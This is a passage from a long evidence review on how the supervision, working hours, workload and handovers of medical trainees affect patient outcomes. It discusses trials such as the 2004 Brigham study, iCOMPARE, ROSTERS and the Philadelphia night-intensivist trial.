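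A British study, *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to answering that second question. It followed patients aged 60 or over at 77 hospitals for four months after surgery. Trainees performed 11,365 of the operations, and in 3,056 of those no consultant (the British term for a senior doctor) was in the theatre. After adjustment, the risk of death was almost the same with and without a consultant in the room. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly deaths occurred in the two groups, was 1.01 (interval 0.88 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference. Quality of life was also similar.

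Patients of the unsupervised trainees had fewer repeat operations, fewer heart attacks and less than half the risk of kidney injury. A consultant's absence would not protect a patient's kidneys, so these patients were probably healthier to begin with, in ways the adjustment did not fully capture. The recorded differences also suggest this, since 11.1% of the unsupervised group had a constantly life-threatening illness, compared with 15.8% of the supervised group. If so, the consultant's absence could have caused a small harm that the equal death rates do not show, but the equal rates could also result from good case selection, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

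Heart surgery, where the stakes are higher, shows a similar result. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery* (2026) included 803 operations led by trainees near the end of their training. Deaths, complications and long-term survival were comparable with those in matched operations led by consultants. The researchers credit the trainees' earlier years of gradually increasing independence, so the result applies to people whom their seniors had already tested thoroughly.

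### Where reviews find a benefit from closer supervision

Reviews of the older literature are more favourable to close supervision. Farnan and colleagues (2012) concluded that it improves both patient care and trainees' education. According to slides hosted by ACOI, an association of US osteopathic internists, the review's search produced about 1,427 citations but only 14 usable studies, and only one of those examined extra senior supervision at night. Kashner and colleagues summarise the benefits as changes in how trainees used resources and followed protocols, and fewer complications from procedures. An appraisal in the Database of Abstracts of Reviews of Effects, *A systematic review* (2013), advised caution about the conclusions because the included studies were of limited quality and the search might have missed others.

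Snowdon and colleagues published two reviews, which covered different outcomes. The 2016 review covered safety and linked supervision to a lower risk of harm, including death, during high-risk invasive procedures such as surgery. The 2017 review excluded deaths and complications. It found that supervision improved the process of care more consistently than patients' health, but this doesn't show whether supervision prevents deaths.

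In their 2017 review, Snowdon and colleagues found two studies in which trainees followed emergency-care guidelines more closely when a senior doctor supervised them directly. In a study of outpatient clinics, direct supervision improved neither the care that trainees gave nor their patients' health. These findings and the estimates for chest and blood vessel surgery suggest that a senior doctor's presence is most useful when the work is urgent or invasive, and least useful when there is time to correct a mistake. People who favour autonomy recommend something fairly similar, although they might choose different cases for direct supervision.

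### What trainees learn by acting alone

The other half of the argument is about the trainees' future patients. A trainee eventually becomes a senior doctor and has to make decisions that nobody checks. *Graded autonomy in medical education* (Halpern and Detsky, 2014) describes how US rules on hours and supervision have gradually eroded the traditional system, in which trainees took on more responsibility each year.

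In the VA records, the share of sampled operations with a trainee as the main surgeon in which the senior surgeon did not scrub fell from 19% in 2005 to 11% in 2018, despite an unexplained jump in 2016. Death rates also fell, which Kashner and colleagues regard as consistent with a benefit from scrubbing, but surgery and hospital care changed in many other ways during those years. Anjaria, Oliver and Kunac (2022), in *Declining surgical resident operative autonomy in acute care surgical cases*, say that the loss of autonomy has left trainees less ready for independent practice.

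The Boston trial shows how a senior doctor's presence on rounds affects trainees. Observers timed 161 rounds. Discussion of established patients took 202 minutes on average whether or not the senior doctor was there, but interns spoke for 55 minutes with the senior doctor present and 64 without. When the senior doctor joined, the share of interns who felt autonomous fell from 91% to 72%, and the share who felt efficient fell from 73% to 55%. Among the more experienced trainees, who normally lead these rounds, the share who felt autonomous fell from 97% to 58%. All 20 senior doctors who answered rated the quality of care highly when they joined the rounds, compared with 16 of 20 when they did not. They may have noticed improvements that the error count missed, or they may just have had more confidence in decisions they had helped to make.

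People plausibly learn to make decisions by making them, and trainees seem to think so. In *Overextending*, Kshetrapal, Teunissen and Eppich interviewed trainees about working at the edge of their ability and warn that too few opportunities for autonomy may leave doctors poorly prepared. But neither the Boston trial nor the VA studies followed trainees into independent practice to see whether those with more autonomy later had healthier patients. Kashner and colleagues also cite a separate VA study in which the amount of work that surgical trainees did, after allowing for supervision, rose between 2004 and 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of independence. Close supervision probably does make training worse in some ways, but nobody has measured how many patients are harmed as a result, so we can't compare that harm with the deaths that Kashner and colleagues estimate.

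### When trainees do not call

This view assumes that trainees will call when they should, and there is good evidence that they often don't. For *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked surgical trainees at four teaching hospitals about critical events among their patients and what they had told the senior surgeon. The trainees had not reported 26 of the 80 events (33%). In 61 of the 80, they believed the patient would be safe without a call. The senior surgeons were not the obstacle, since trainees said every senior they contacted was receptive.

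The trainees may have been wrong about some of the events they didn't report. Discussing an event with a senior surgeon changed the patient's treatment in 18 of 54 cases. If calls would have changed treatment equally often in the 26 unreported events, about nine patients missed a change of plan. The true number could be lower, because trainees presumably called about the more difficult problems. All 18 changes could even have come from the 19 events in which trainees thought a call was necessary, which would mean their judgement was rather good. The study also did not show that the changes made patients better off. Still, when senior surgeons visited patients at weekends, they altered the trainees' plans 46% of the time, which suggests that they would have changed many plans the trainees were content with.

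Some trainees don't ask for help even when they have doubts. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, observed teams at three Canadian teaching hospitals for 216 hours and interviewed 36 people about videotaped scenarios. They concluded that trainees deciding whether to ask for help consider their own credibility as well as the patient's needs. A related study, *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, describes trainees as reluctant to ask unless they think help is absolutely necessary. This is a problem for the case for autonomy, because the seniors who grant it are the people trainees want to impress, and a trainee who calls often may fear being trusted with less.

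The Harvard hospitals responded by taking much of the decision about when to call away from the trainee. Their malpractice insurer, CRICO, had found communication failures in 70% of malpractice cases related to surgery. CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* describes a card that lists the events for which a trainee must phone the senior surgeon, day or night. These events include significant neurological changes, major wound complications, unplanned blood transfusions and medication errors that need treatment, according to MDedge's *Explicit guidelines improve resident attending communication*. A trainee must also call if a nurse asks them to or if they are worried. Others can't judge a trainee's competence from a call the rules require, so making one should hurt the trainee's credibility less.

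After the hospitals introduced the rules, trainees failed to report only one of 47 critical events (2%), according to MDedge. The drop from 33% is much too large to be chance, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so trainees may also have called more because they knew researchers would ask about it. CRICO's *A Policy-Based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (2011) reports fewer "potentially harmful communication breakdowns" but does not show how many patients the rules saved from harm.

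Trainees who call more reliably also take up more of the senior surgeon's time. If they report 98% of critical events instead of 67%, the senior gets about 45% more calls for the same number of events. More of those calls will coincide, so rules that make it safer to leave trainees alone may also reduce how many trainees one senior can cover.

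## The view that the workload of the person doing the work matters most

A trainee who is too tired or too busy to notice that a patient is getting worse will not call anyone. Some doctors therefore think that how many patients each trainee has and how long the trainee has been awake matter more than how many trainees one senior doctor supervises. On this view, a hospital trying to prevent deaths like Libby Zion's would start by giving interns fewer patients and more sleep.

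Most of the evidence comes from attempts to shorten trainees' working hours. Shorter hours allow more rest, but unless the hospital hires more trainees, each trainee also has more patients while on duty. Trials of shorter shifts can therefore test workload as well, and the largest one in intensive care did so by accident.

### The limits of 2003, 2011 and 2017

New York acted on the Bell Commission's proposals, but the rest of the United States was slow to follow. According to a timeline in ENTtoday, ACGME set an 80-hour weekly limit for four specialties in 1990. In 2003 it extended the limit to every specialty, with one day off in seven and a maximum shift of 24 hours. MDedge's *Duty Hours* adds that individual programmes could apply to raise the weekly limit to as much as 88 hours.

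A trainee could still start work on Monday morning and go home on Tuesday. In 2008 the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the country on health policy, recommended that no trainee work more than 16 hours without sleep. It also warned hospitals not to shorten hours without hiring more staff, as Rahman, Sullivan and colleagues recall in *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* (2021). In 2011 ACGME adopted the 16-hour limit for interns only, with no money for extra staff and no firm limit on workload.

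ACGME withdrew the limit in 2017. Interns can again work for 24 hours, plus up to four more to hand over their patients. ACGME (2017) described the new rules as "flexibility within a maximum", because the 80-hour weekly limit remained. By then a large trial in surgery had found no benefit from the shift limits, but the death rates from a similar trial in general medicine were not published until 2019.

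### A trial that kept workload constant

The best evidence that long shifts are dangerous is a randomised trial in intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Effect of reducing interns' work hours on serious medical errors* (2004), Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues compared a traditional schedule, in which every other shift lasted 24 hours or more, with one with no such shifts and fewer hours a week. Observers followed the interns continuously, and two doctors rated each incident without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

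Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule of long shifts than on the shorter one (136.0 against 100.1 per 1,000 patient-days). The difference was greatest for serious diagnostic errors, which were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule (18.6 against 3.3). Serious medication errors were 21% more common. Serious errors that nobody intercepted were 57% more common, so nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors did not make up for the interns' tiredness.

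Subtracting the interns' errors from each unit's total shows that other staff made about 57 errors per 1,000 patient-days under the traditional schedule and 58 under the shorter one. This supports the result, because if sicker patients or keener observers had caused the difference in interns' errors, other staff's errors would probably have changed too.

The researchers also put four trainees on the roster during the shorter schedule instead of three, which ACGME did not require in 2011. They did this so that each trainee would have about the same number of patients during the day despite working fewer hours. Because the trial added a third more trainees when it shortened shifts, it can't show the effect of shorter shifts alone.

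The trial covered only 2,203 patient-days at one hospital, but a national survey of 2,737 interns had similar results. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* compared each intern's months with and without shifts of at least 24 hours. The odds that an intern reported a significant error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four of these shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. These figures are weaker evidence than the trial's, because the interns decided for themselves which errors were due to fatigue, and months with many long shifts may also have had many patients.

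However, *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of French recommendations on intensive care staffing, cites a trial by Parshuram and colleagues that compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules for trainees. The trial found no difference in harm to patients, trainees' well-being or continuity of care.

### Two national trials of flexible hours

In the 2014–2015 academic year, researchers tested the 2011 limits on a much larger scale in a trial called FIRST. They randomly assigned 117 US general surgery programmes either to the standard rules or to flexible rules with no maximum shift length and no minimum time off between shifts. Rates of death and serious complications within 30 days of surgery did not differ detectably between the groups.

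The second trial, iCOMPARE, did the same for general medicine a year later. In its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, 63 programmes were to follow either the 2011 rules or more flexible ones. The main measure was the change in each programme's death rate among Medicare patients with certain illnesses, from the year before the trial to the trial year.

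Both were **noninferiority trials**, in which researchers test whether they can rule out that a new arrangement is worse by more than a margin they chose in advance, rather than whether it is better. In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point.

| Programmes | Deaths within 30 days, year before | Deaths within 30 days, trial year | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible hours | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 points |
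| 16-hour limit for interns | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 points |

Deaths fell by about 0.4 percentage points more in the programmes that kept the 16-hour limit. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data were also compatible with a disadvantage for flexible hours of up to 0.93 points, or about one more death in every 108 patients. This was just under the margin, so flexible hours passed the test for deaths. They did not pass it for readmissions within 30 days or for long hospital stays.

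A margin of one point is generous, since it is larger than the difference that Burns and colleagues found between anaesthesiologists with light and heavy coverage. Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, calculate that the margin would have allowed 2,646 additional deaths in the trial. They also point out that trainees in both groups worked similar total hours, and that few programmes with flexible hours made much use of 28-hour shifts. If so, the two groups differed more in their rules than in how they worked.

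Their other objection is that an intern's order passes through more experienced trainees, senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses before it reaches the patient, so even a large increase in interns' errors might barely change the number of deaths. The 2004 trial, which found a large effect on errors, and iCOMPARE, which found no effect on deaths that it could distinguish from chance, could therefore both be right.

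Neither FIRST nor iCOMPARE specified how hospitals should shorten shifts, and FIRST collected no data on how many patients each trainee had. A programme with a 16-hour limit might have hired more people or spread the same patients among fewer trainees. iCOMPARE also included only programmes with at least one hospital in the upper half for trainees per bed, according to NHLBI's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*. Hospitals with fewer trainees might have had more trouble with the limit.

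### ROSTERS

Landrigan and Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who also worked on the 2004 trial, wanted to repeat that trial's success at more hospitals. Their new trial, ROSTERS, ran from 2013 to 2017 in six US intensive care units for children. The trainees were in their second or third year, so ACGME's changing rules for interns did not affect them.

Each unit used both schedules, in random order, for eight months each, with four months beforehand to get used to the change. On the traditional schedule, every third or fourth shift lasted 24 hours or more. On the new one, trainees rotated through day and night shifts of no more than 16 hours. Doctors followed the trainees around the clock for 72,102 hours, while nurses searched the patients' charts and collected reports from staff. Two other doctors then classified each suspected error without knowing which unit or schedule it came from.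 The trial covered 38,821 patient-days, almost 18 times as many as in 2004.

Trainees slept more and were more alert on the new schedule. In *Effects on Resident Work Hours, Sleep Duration, and Work Experience* (2019), Barger and colleagues report that weekly work fell from 68.4 hours to 61.9 and weekly sleep rose from 49.1 hours to 52.9. The share of days on which trainees slept less than four hours fell from 25% to 9%. Rahman and colleagues gave trainees a ten-minute test of how fast they could react to a signal, and counted a response slower than half a second as a failure of attention. Trainees averaged 6.8 failures per test on the traditional schedule and 2.9 on the new one.

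Yet trainees made serious errors more often on the new schedule, at 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0, a difference of 23%. After the researchers allowed for differences between units and for the order of the schedules, the rate was 1.53 times as high on the shorter shifts (interval 1.37 to 1.72). Most of these errors were near misses, but the rate of errors that harmed a patient was about four times as high on the shorter shifts (interval 2.9 to 5.5).

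The average hides enormous differences between the units. In the table, a figure above 1 means more serious errors on the shorter shifts.

| Unit | Serious errors by trainees (95% interval) | Serious errors by all staff (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.57) |
| B | 1.25 (0.92 to 1.70) | 1.06 (0.84 to 1.34) |
| C | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08) | 1.20 (1.04 to 1.38) |
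| D | 1.51 (1.32 to 1.73) | 1.63 (1.44 to 1.85) |
| E | 5.90 (3.48 to 10.00) | 4.05 (3.14 to 5.22) |
| F | 2.38 (1.76 to 3.22) | 2.19 (1.73 to 2.77) |

Shorter shifts removed three-quarters of the trainees' errors in unit A, but in unit E errors were almost six times as common under the new schedule. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, so something about the units must have determined whether the shorter shifts helped.

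### Patients per trainee

The trial's safety board asked Czeisler and Landrigan to find the cause. After a year's work, they concluded that workload was the most likely explanation. The 2004 trial had added trainees, but these units had not, and the average number of patients per trainee rose 31%, from 6.7 to 8.8.

Shorter hours alone would not have raised the number of patients per trainee this much. If five trainees share 14 patients and each works 68.4 hours a week, they provide 342 hours of cover for the 168 hours in a week. About two trainees are then on duty at any time, with 6.9 patients each. At 61.9 hours a week, each trainee on duty has 7.6 patients, only 10% more. Patient-days were also 7% higher during the new schedule. The rest of the rise presumably came from how each unit arranged its shifts, which the researchers left to the hospitals.

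In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* (2020), Czeisler says that at the start, one unit had four or five patients per trainee on the traditional schedule, while another had 10. ACGME allows an intern 10 patients on a general ward, where most patients are far less ill. Czeisler says that adding a quarter to such a load takes a unit to "a breaking point".

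The results fit this account fairly well. Errors increased in the three units that started with the most patients per trainee and fell in the unit that started with the fewest. There are 60 ways to assign three bad results, two neutral ones and one good one to six units, so if workload were irrelevant, this pattern would appear about once in 60 times. The match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the results. They could consider handover methods, unit layouts, senior staff and patients' illnesses as well as workload, so some factor was likely to fit.

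### Why the adjusted results disagree

The researchers next tried to estimate what shorter shifts would have done if workload had stayed the same. The result depended on how they entered workload into the statistical model. When they treated it as a continuous quantity, the relative risk of a serious error on the shorter shifts fell from 1.53 to 0.54, or about half as many errors as on the long ones. When they sorted it into four bands, the relative risk was 0.74. With three bands it was 1.32, still meaning more errors on the shorter shifts.

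The final column below shows roughly how much the extra patients must have multiplied errors for each estimate to fit the overall result of 1.53. For example, 1.53 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 2.8.

| Workload in the model | Effect of shorter shifts at constant workload | Implied effect of the extra patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 0.54 (0.35 to 0.85) | 2.8 times as many errors |
| Four bands | 0.74 | 2.1 times as many errors |
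| Three bands | 1.32 | 1.2 times as many errors |

So a 31% increase in patients either nearly tripled the error rate or raised it by about a sixth. All three models used the same data.

They disagree because the trial contains very little information about workload. The researchers had one average workload figure for each of the six units on each schedule, 12 in total. Workload also rose in every unit when shifts became shorter, by between 22% and 30% according to Rahman and colleagues, so workload and shift length rarely changed separately. The estimated effect of workload therefore depends mostly on small differences in how much each unit's workload changed, and moving one unit into a different band can alter the estimate a great deal.

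Shorter shifts seem to have helped where workload was light and hurt where it was heavy, so no single figure can describe their effect. Randomisation makes the comparison between schedules fair, but nobody assigned workloads at random, and units with 10 patients per trainee may differ from units with five in many other ways. The researchers call these analyses exploratory for such reasons, and say they did not set out to test workload.

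Other accounts have been less cautious. Czeisler told Brigham and Women's Hospital that the new schedule was associated with 50% fewer errors after adjustment for workload, a figure that matches only the first model. Rahman and colleagues had a similar result among the trainees who took the attention tests, where the relative risk fell from 1.70 to 0.48 after adjustment. However, they had the same difficulty separating workload from schedule. The French guidelines simply say that the difference between the schedules disappeared.

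The attention tests give a separate reason to doubt that better rest halved the error rate. Rahman and colleagues found that a trainee's error rate was about 1% higher for each additional failure of attention. The new schedule reduced failures by 3.9 per test, so on that estimate it would have reduced errors by only about 4%. Sleep could also prevent errors in ways that a reaction test does not measure, such as by improving judgement, and the large effect on diagnosis in the 2004 trial suggests it may.

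The trainees' workload also doesn't easily explain the errors of other staff. Subtracting the trainees' errors from each unit's total, as for the 2004 trial, leaves about 53 errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 84 on the new one. That is a rise of about 60%, compared with 23% for the trainees' own errors in the same raw figures. Overworked trainees could have caused some of the other staff's errors, for instance by leaving nurses to wait for instructions or by failing to catch a colleague's mistake. Something else in the units may also have got worse, or the observers, who knew which schedule was running, may have recorded more errors during the new one.

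### Handovers as a rival explanation

Shorter shifts mean more patient handovers, and each handover is a chance to lose information, such as a test result that someone still needs to check. Supporters of long shifts have always made this argument, and the malpractice claims that Singh and colleagues reviewed give it some support.

Handovers increased in ROSTERS too, by about 25% according to Brigham and Women's Hospital. On the traditional schedule, a trainee who stayed overnight could keep their daytime patients, but on the new one, trainees handed every patient to a different trainee in the evening.

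The ROSTERS researchers doubt that handovers explain their results. Handovers increased in all six units, but only three had more errors and one had far fewer. In the 2004 trial, handovers also increased and errors fell. The comparison with 2004 is a good argument, but the comparison between units is weaker, because workload also rose in all six and the same reasoning would rule it out too. In favour of workload, the units started from very different levels, so a similar increase could have been harmless in one and dangerous in another. The effect of extra handovers could also have varied if some units were better at them. The researchers compared the units' handover methods and found no obvious pattern, though with six units only a strong one would show. The two explanations may also overlap, since a trainee who passes on 12 patients has more to explain, and probably less time for each,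 than one who passes on five.

Operations provide a more direct test, because the anaesthesiologist sometimes leaves partway through and a colleague takes over. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combined 14 studies with more than a million patients and estimated that the risk of death or a major complication was 44% higher after a handover (interval 23% to 69%).

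That figure looks much too high. The review lists the adjusted result of each of the eight studies behind it. In six, the main odds ratio was between 0.89 and 1.09, meaning anything from slightly fewer bad outcomes after a handover to slightly more. The other two found increases of around 20% to 45%. No ordinary average of these eight results comes to 44%, so the review may have combined unadjusted figures. Adjustment is essential because a long or difficult operation is more likely both to run past the end of a shift and to harm the patient.

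Only one of the 14 studies, by Meersch and colleagues, assigned handovers at random. It included 1,772 patients having major surgery in Germany, about half of whom had a complete change of anaesthesiologist during the operation. The odds of death, readmission or a serious complication were slightly lower with a handover (odds ratio 0.89), but the interval of 0.72 to 1.10 includes no effect. A planned handover of one patient between two fully trained doctors therefore seems to do little harm, if any. An evening handover of a whole intensive care unit between trainees is much harder, and the risk could be greater. Zou and colleagues also cite evidence that a standard handover procedure reduced medical errors by 23%, which would be hard to achieve if ordinary handovers were harmless.

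### Rest, workload and handovers changed together

Shorter shifts changed how much trainees slept, how many patients they had and how often those patients were handed over. The 2004 trial kept workload constant but not handovers, and ROSTERS kept neither constant. A trial could isolate the effect of workload by giving all units the same short shifts and only some of them an extra trainee, but no such trial seems to exist.

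Comparing the 2004 trial with ROSTERS is a crude substitute. Sleep improved and handovers increased in both, but workload rose only in ROSTERS. The relative risk of errors on shorter shifts was 0.74 in the 2004 trial and 1.53 in ROSTERS. If the trials were otherwise alike, the extra patients would have roughly doubled the number of errors, which happens to match the middle estimate in the table above. But the 2004 trial took place at a single hospital with interns, while ROSTERS took place at six hospitals with more experienced trainees and only children as patients. The comparison makes a harmful effect of workload more believable but is weak evidence of its size.

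Landrigan told Brigham and Women's Hospital that research on doctors' workloads is surprisingly sparse compared with the many studies of nurses, whose workloads are sometimes limited by law. Massachusetts limits an intensive care nurse to two patients. The case that workload matters most therefore depends heavily on an unplanned feature of one trial. That trial is fairly strong evidence that shortening shifts without adding staff can be dangerous, but it does not show that workload matters more than supervision, because none of these trials varied supervision.

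ROSTERS shows how a ratio of trainees to supervisors can mislead. The new schedule put about a quarter fewer trainees on duty for each patient, so a unit that kept the same number of senior doctors would have had fewer trainees per senior. Anyone who judged safety by that ratio would have expected errors to fall.

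## Whether a senior doctor in the building overnight improves outcomes

After Libby Zion's death, New York required hospitals to have experienced doctors on site around the clock. The rule is based on the assumption that doctors can do something in the building that they can't do by phone. Researchers can test this more cleanly than most questions about supervision, because a hospital can bring the senior doctor in from home while keeping the same trainees, nurses and beds.

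Many hospitals began keeping a senior doctor in the building overnight before anyone had run such a test. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) cites surveys in which a third of US academic intensive care units and nearly three-quarters of European units had an intensivist in the hospital at night. The practice was rarer in the units covered by *Overnight staffing in Canadian neonatal and pediatric intensive care units*, where only eight of 53 had a senior doctor in the building overnight.

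### Random weeks in Philadelphia

Kerlin and colleagues ran their trial for a year in a 24-bed intensive care unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Three trainees worked in the unit every night. In weeks chosen at random, an intensivist joined them from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the trainees could phone the two daytime intensivists at home, or the unit's fellows (doctors taking further training in intensive care).

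Trainees were expected to discuss every admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, so they did not have to judge whether a problem was worth a call. The later Harvard rules required much the same for surgical patients. The trial therefore compared having a senior doctor present with phone calls that trainees had to make. The intensivists at home took a median of two calls a night, while those who stayed in the unit examined a median of four new patients and two existing ones.

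The main outcome was how long patients stayed in intensive care. The rate ratio for leaving the unit was 0.98 (interval 0.88 to 1.09); a ratio above 1 would mean that patients left sooner when an intensivist was there on their first night. The other outcomes, for 1,598 patients, showed no clearer benefit.

| Outcome | Intensivist in the unit | Intensivist on the phone | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
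| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died in intensive care | 18.8% | 17.9% | 1.07 (0.90 to 1.28) |
| Died in hospital | 24.8% | 22.8% | 1.08 (0.93 to 1.25) |
| Back in intensive care within 48 hours | 5.3% | 3.3% | 1.56 (0.84 to 2.89) |
| Went home from hospital | 38.7% | 40.4% | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

The interval for deaths in intensive care has a lower end of 0.90, so the data do not fit a reduction of much more than 10%. With 17.9% of patients dying under phone cover, a 10% reduction would save one patient in every 56. The trial could easily have missed a 5% reduction, which would save about 14 lives a year in a unit of this size. It would also have missed an effect as small as the one Burns and colleagues found in anaesthesia.

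Kerlin was more definite in Fierce Healthcare's *Patient outcomes unaffected by nighttime ICU docs*, saying that with a senior doctor on call a patient "will do as well as if the senior doctor was at their bedside". The data suggest only that any difference is probably not large in a unit like this one.

Several checks make that weaker claim fairly solid. Some patients stayed long enough to have both kinds of cover, which would make a difference harder to detect, but the rate ratio was also 0.98 among the 1,072 patients who had only one kind. The unit was busy at night, when 61% of its patients arrived, so an intensivist had plenty of chances to help. Among the patients who arrived at night, the relative risk of dying in intensive care was 1.02 (0.82 to 1.27). Kerlin and colleagues also found no sign that the sickest patients left the unit sooner with an intensivist present, or that having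 one there helped more when the trainees were newest.

However, the trial also changed which doctor was responsible at night. The intensivist who came in at night took over all the patients from colleagues who had treated them that day, whereas in the phone weeks the daytime intensivists remained responsible. Kerlin and colleagues suggest that this loss of continuity may have harmed some patients and so cancelled out a benefit to others. A trial in which the same doctor either stayed overnight or went home would avoid the problem, but few doctors could work that schedule for long.

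Most of the 41 trainees who answered a survey thought that having the intensivist there overnight improved care and their own education while leaving them enough autonomy, although 50 others did not reply and the questions were worded favourably. Senior doctors were less well received when they joined morning rounds in the Boston trial. The review *Intensivist staffing and outcome in the ICU* lists burnout and damage to health among the drawbacks for seniors of staying overnight.

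### Units with little specialist cover by day

The Philadelphia unit had intensivists in charge all day, so they had probably made most of the important decisions before they went home. Kerlin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wallace and colleagues (2012) which suggests that night cover matters more in units where intensivists are not in charge during the day. The study covered 65,752 patients in 49 US units, which were grouped by whether an intensivist had to be involved in every patient's care during the day.

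Where that involvement was optional, patients had 38% lower odds of dying in hospital if the unit had an intensivist at night (odds ratio 0.62, interval 0.39 to 0.97). Where it was compulsory, the odds ratio was 1.08 (0.63 to 1.84). An odds ratio of 0.62 would cut a death rate of 13% to about 8.5%, which is a very large effect for a change in the night rota. The estimate depends on only six units that had intensivists at night but not necessarily by day, and those six may have been better in other ways. In a second set of records, from Pennsylvania, the benefit in units with weak daytime cover was smaller (odds ratio 0.83, 0.69 to 0.99), and the difference between the two kinds of unit could have been chance.

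Later and larger data do not show the pattern. Among 270,742 patients in 143 US units, the odds of death were almost the same without a night intensivist as with one (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.92 to 1.15), and daytime staffing made no clear difference to that result. In the same data, patients in units with no doctor at all at night had 21% lower odds of dying than patients in units with a night intensivist. Removing every doctor is unlikely to save lives, and units without night doctors also placed fewer new limits on life support, so differences in how they treated dying patients may explain the result. If so, similar differences could have produced Wallace's result, or could be hiding a real benefit of night intensivists in the larger data.

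*An official American Thoracic Society systematic review* (2017) found 18 studies of night intensivists and pooled the four most comparable, including the Philadelphia trial. The odds ratio for death was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.29. Splitting the studies by daytime staffing gave similar results. The interval is wider than the trial's because the method allows for real differences between hospitals. The pooled result makes it more likely that the finding applies outside Philadelphia, but it doesn't rule out any benefit smaller than those the trial had already ruled out.

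Most of this evidence fits the conclusion of *Do Intensivist Staffing Patterns Influence Hospital Mortality Following ICU Admission?* (Wilcox, Chong and colleagues, 2013), a review of 52 studies. It found that fewer patients died where intensivists were closely involved by day, and that having an intensivist present 24 hours a day brought no further improvement. In England, where a trainee usually covers the unit at night with an intensivist on call, *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no link between the type of night cover and deaths.

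*Off hour admission to an intensivist-led ICU* found no higher death rate among patients who arrived at night or other off hours in three Dutch units, where intensivists were on call at those times but not routinely present. However, the intensivist on duty had no other work, saw every unstable patient and personally supervised all critical procedures, such as putting in a breathing tube. The study shows that a senior doctor can safely leave between emergencies, but it provides little evidence about supervisors who never come in.

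### General wards and a labour ward

Patients on general wards are less ill, so a senior doctor has less to do there at night and less harm to prevent. In September 2012, Penn State's Hershey Medical Center put a hospitalist on site every night to supervise the trainees on its general medical wards. Until then, the trainees had mostly relied on senior doctors by phone. The hospitalists spent about four hours of each 12-hour shift supervising.

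Outcomes barely changed among 6,484 patients who arrived at night before or after the switch. Deaths went from 1.1% to 0.9% and transfers to intensive care from 3.5% to 4.2%, and both differences could easily be chance. Only about 64 patients died, so by a rough calculation the data fit anything from half as many deaths with a hospitalist on site to a third more. Even if the increase in transfers is real, it is hard to interpret, because transfers would rise if hospitalists noticed deterioration earlier or if they failed to prevent it.

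Data from Toronto General Hospital suggest a benefit. Of 133 patients admitted by trainees, 14 died in hospital (10.5%), compared with 19 of 339 admitted by overnight hospitalists (5.6%). If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the hospitalists were admitting patients in place of trainees, so the data compare senior and junior doctors doing the same job. They don't show whether the trainees would have done better with a senior doctor nearby.

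A senior doctor's presence may also make trainees more willing to ask for help. In a large survey, trainees at hospitals with overnight hospitalists reported fewer barriers to contacting a supervisor at night. This could matter a lot on wards where trainees choose when to call, given how often the Harvard surgical trainees did not call before they had rules. It would matter less in a unit like Philadelphia's, where trainees had to call.

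*Weekend Mortality in an Italian Hospital* compared ward emergencies in which an intensivist came immediately from within the hospital with those in which one came later from outside, and found lower mortality with the immediate response. However, the immediate responses happened on weekdays and the delayed ones at nights, weekends and holidays, so anything else that is worse out of hours could have contributed to the difference.

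Childbirth combines long quiet periods with emergencies in which minutes count, so having a senior doctor on site ought to help. *24 hour consultant obstetrician presence on the labour ward and intrapartum outcomes* (Morad, Pitches and colleagues, 2021) covers a large English maternity unit that had three less senior obstetricians on duty at all times. Until July 2014, its consultants went home at 8 p.m. and were on call overnight. After that, one stayed in the building, which cost an extra £778,000 a year.

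The share of babies who died or needed urgent intensive treatment rose from 2.07% in the three years before the change to 2.72% in the three years after. The share had already been rising by about 9% a year, and the change did not clearly alter that trend. Among babies born at 37 weeks or later, the share had been rising but began to fall after the change. This may be the fairer comparison, because in 2014 the hospital also began directing more women in very premature labour to this unit. But the consultants' daytime hours stayed the same, so any benefit should have appeared mainly among babies born at night, and Morad and colleagues found no substantial difference by time of day. The hospital ended the scheme in 2017 for lack of money, before anyone had analysed the results.

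### Weekends in English hospitals

Senior doctors are scarce at weekends as well as at night. *Effect of ICU Out-of-Hours Admission on Mortality* (2017) pooled studies of 902,551 intensive care patients and found that those admitted at weekends were more likely to die than those admitted on weekdays. Patients admitted at night were no more likely to die than those admitted by day. The British government blamed the higher weekend death rate on a shortage of hospital doctors, particularly consultants, and planned to extend weekend services at an estimated cost of more than £1 billion.

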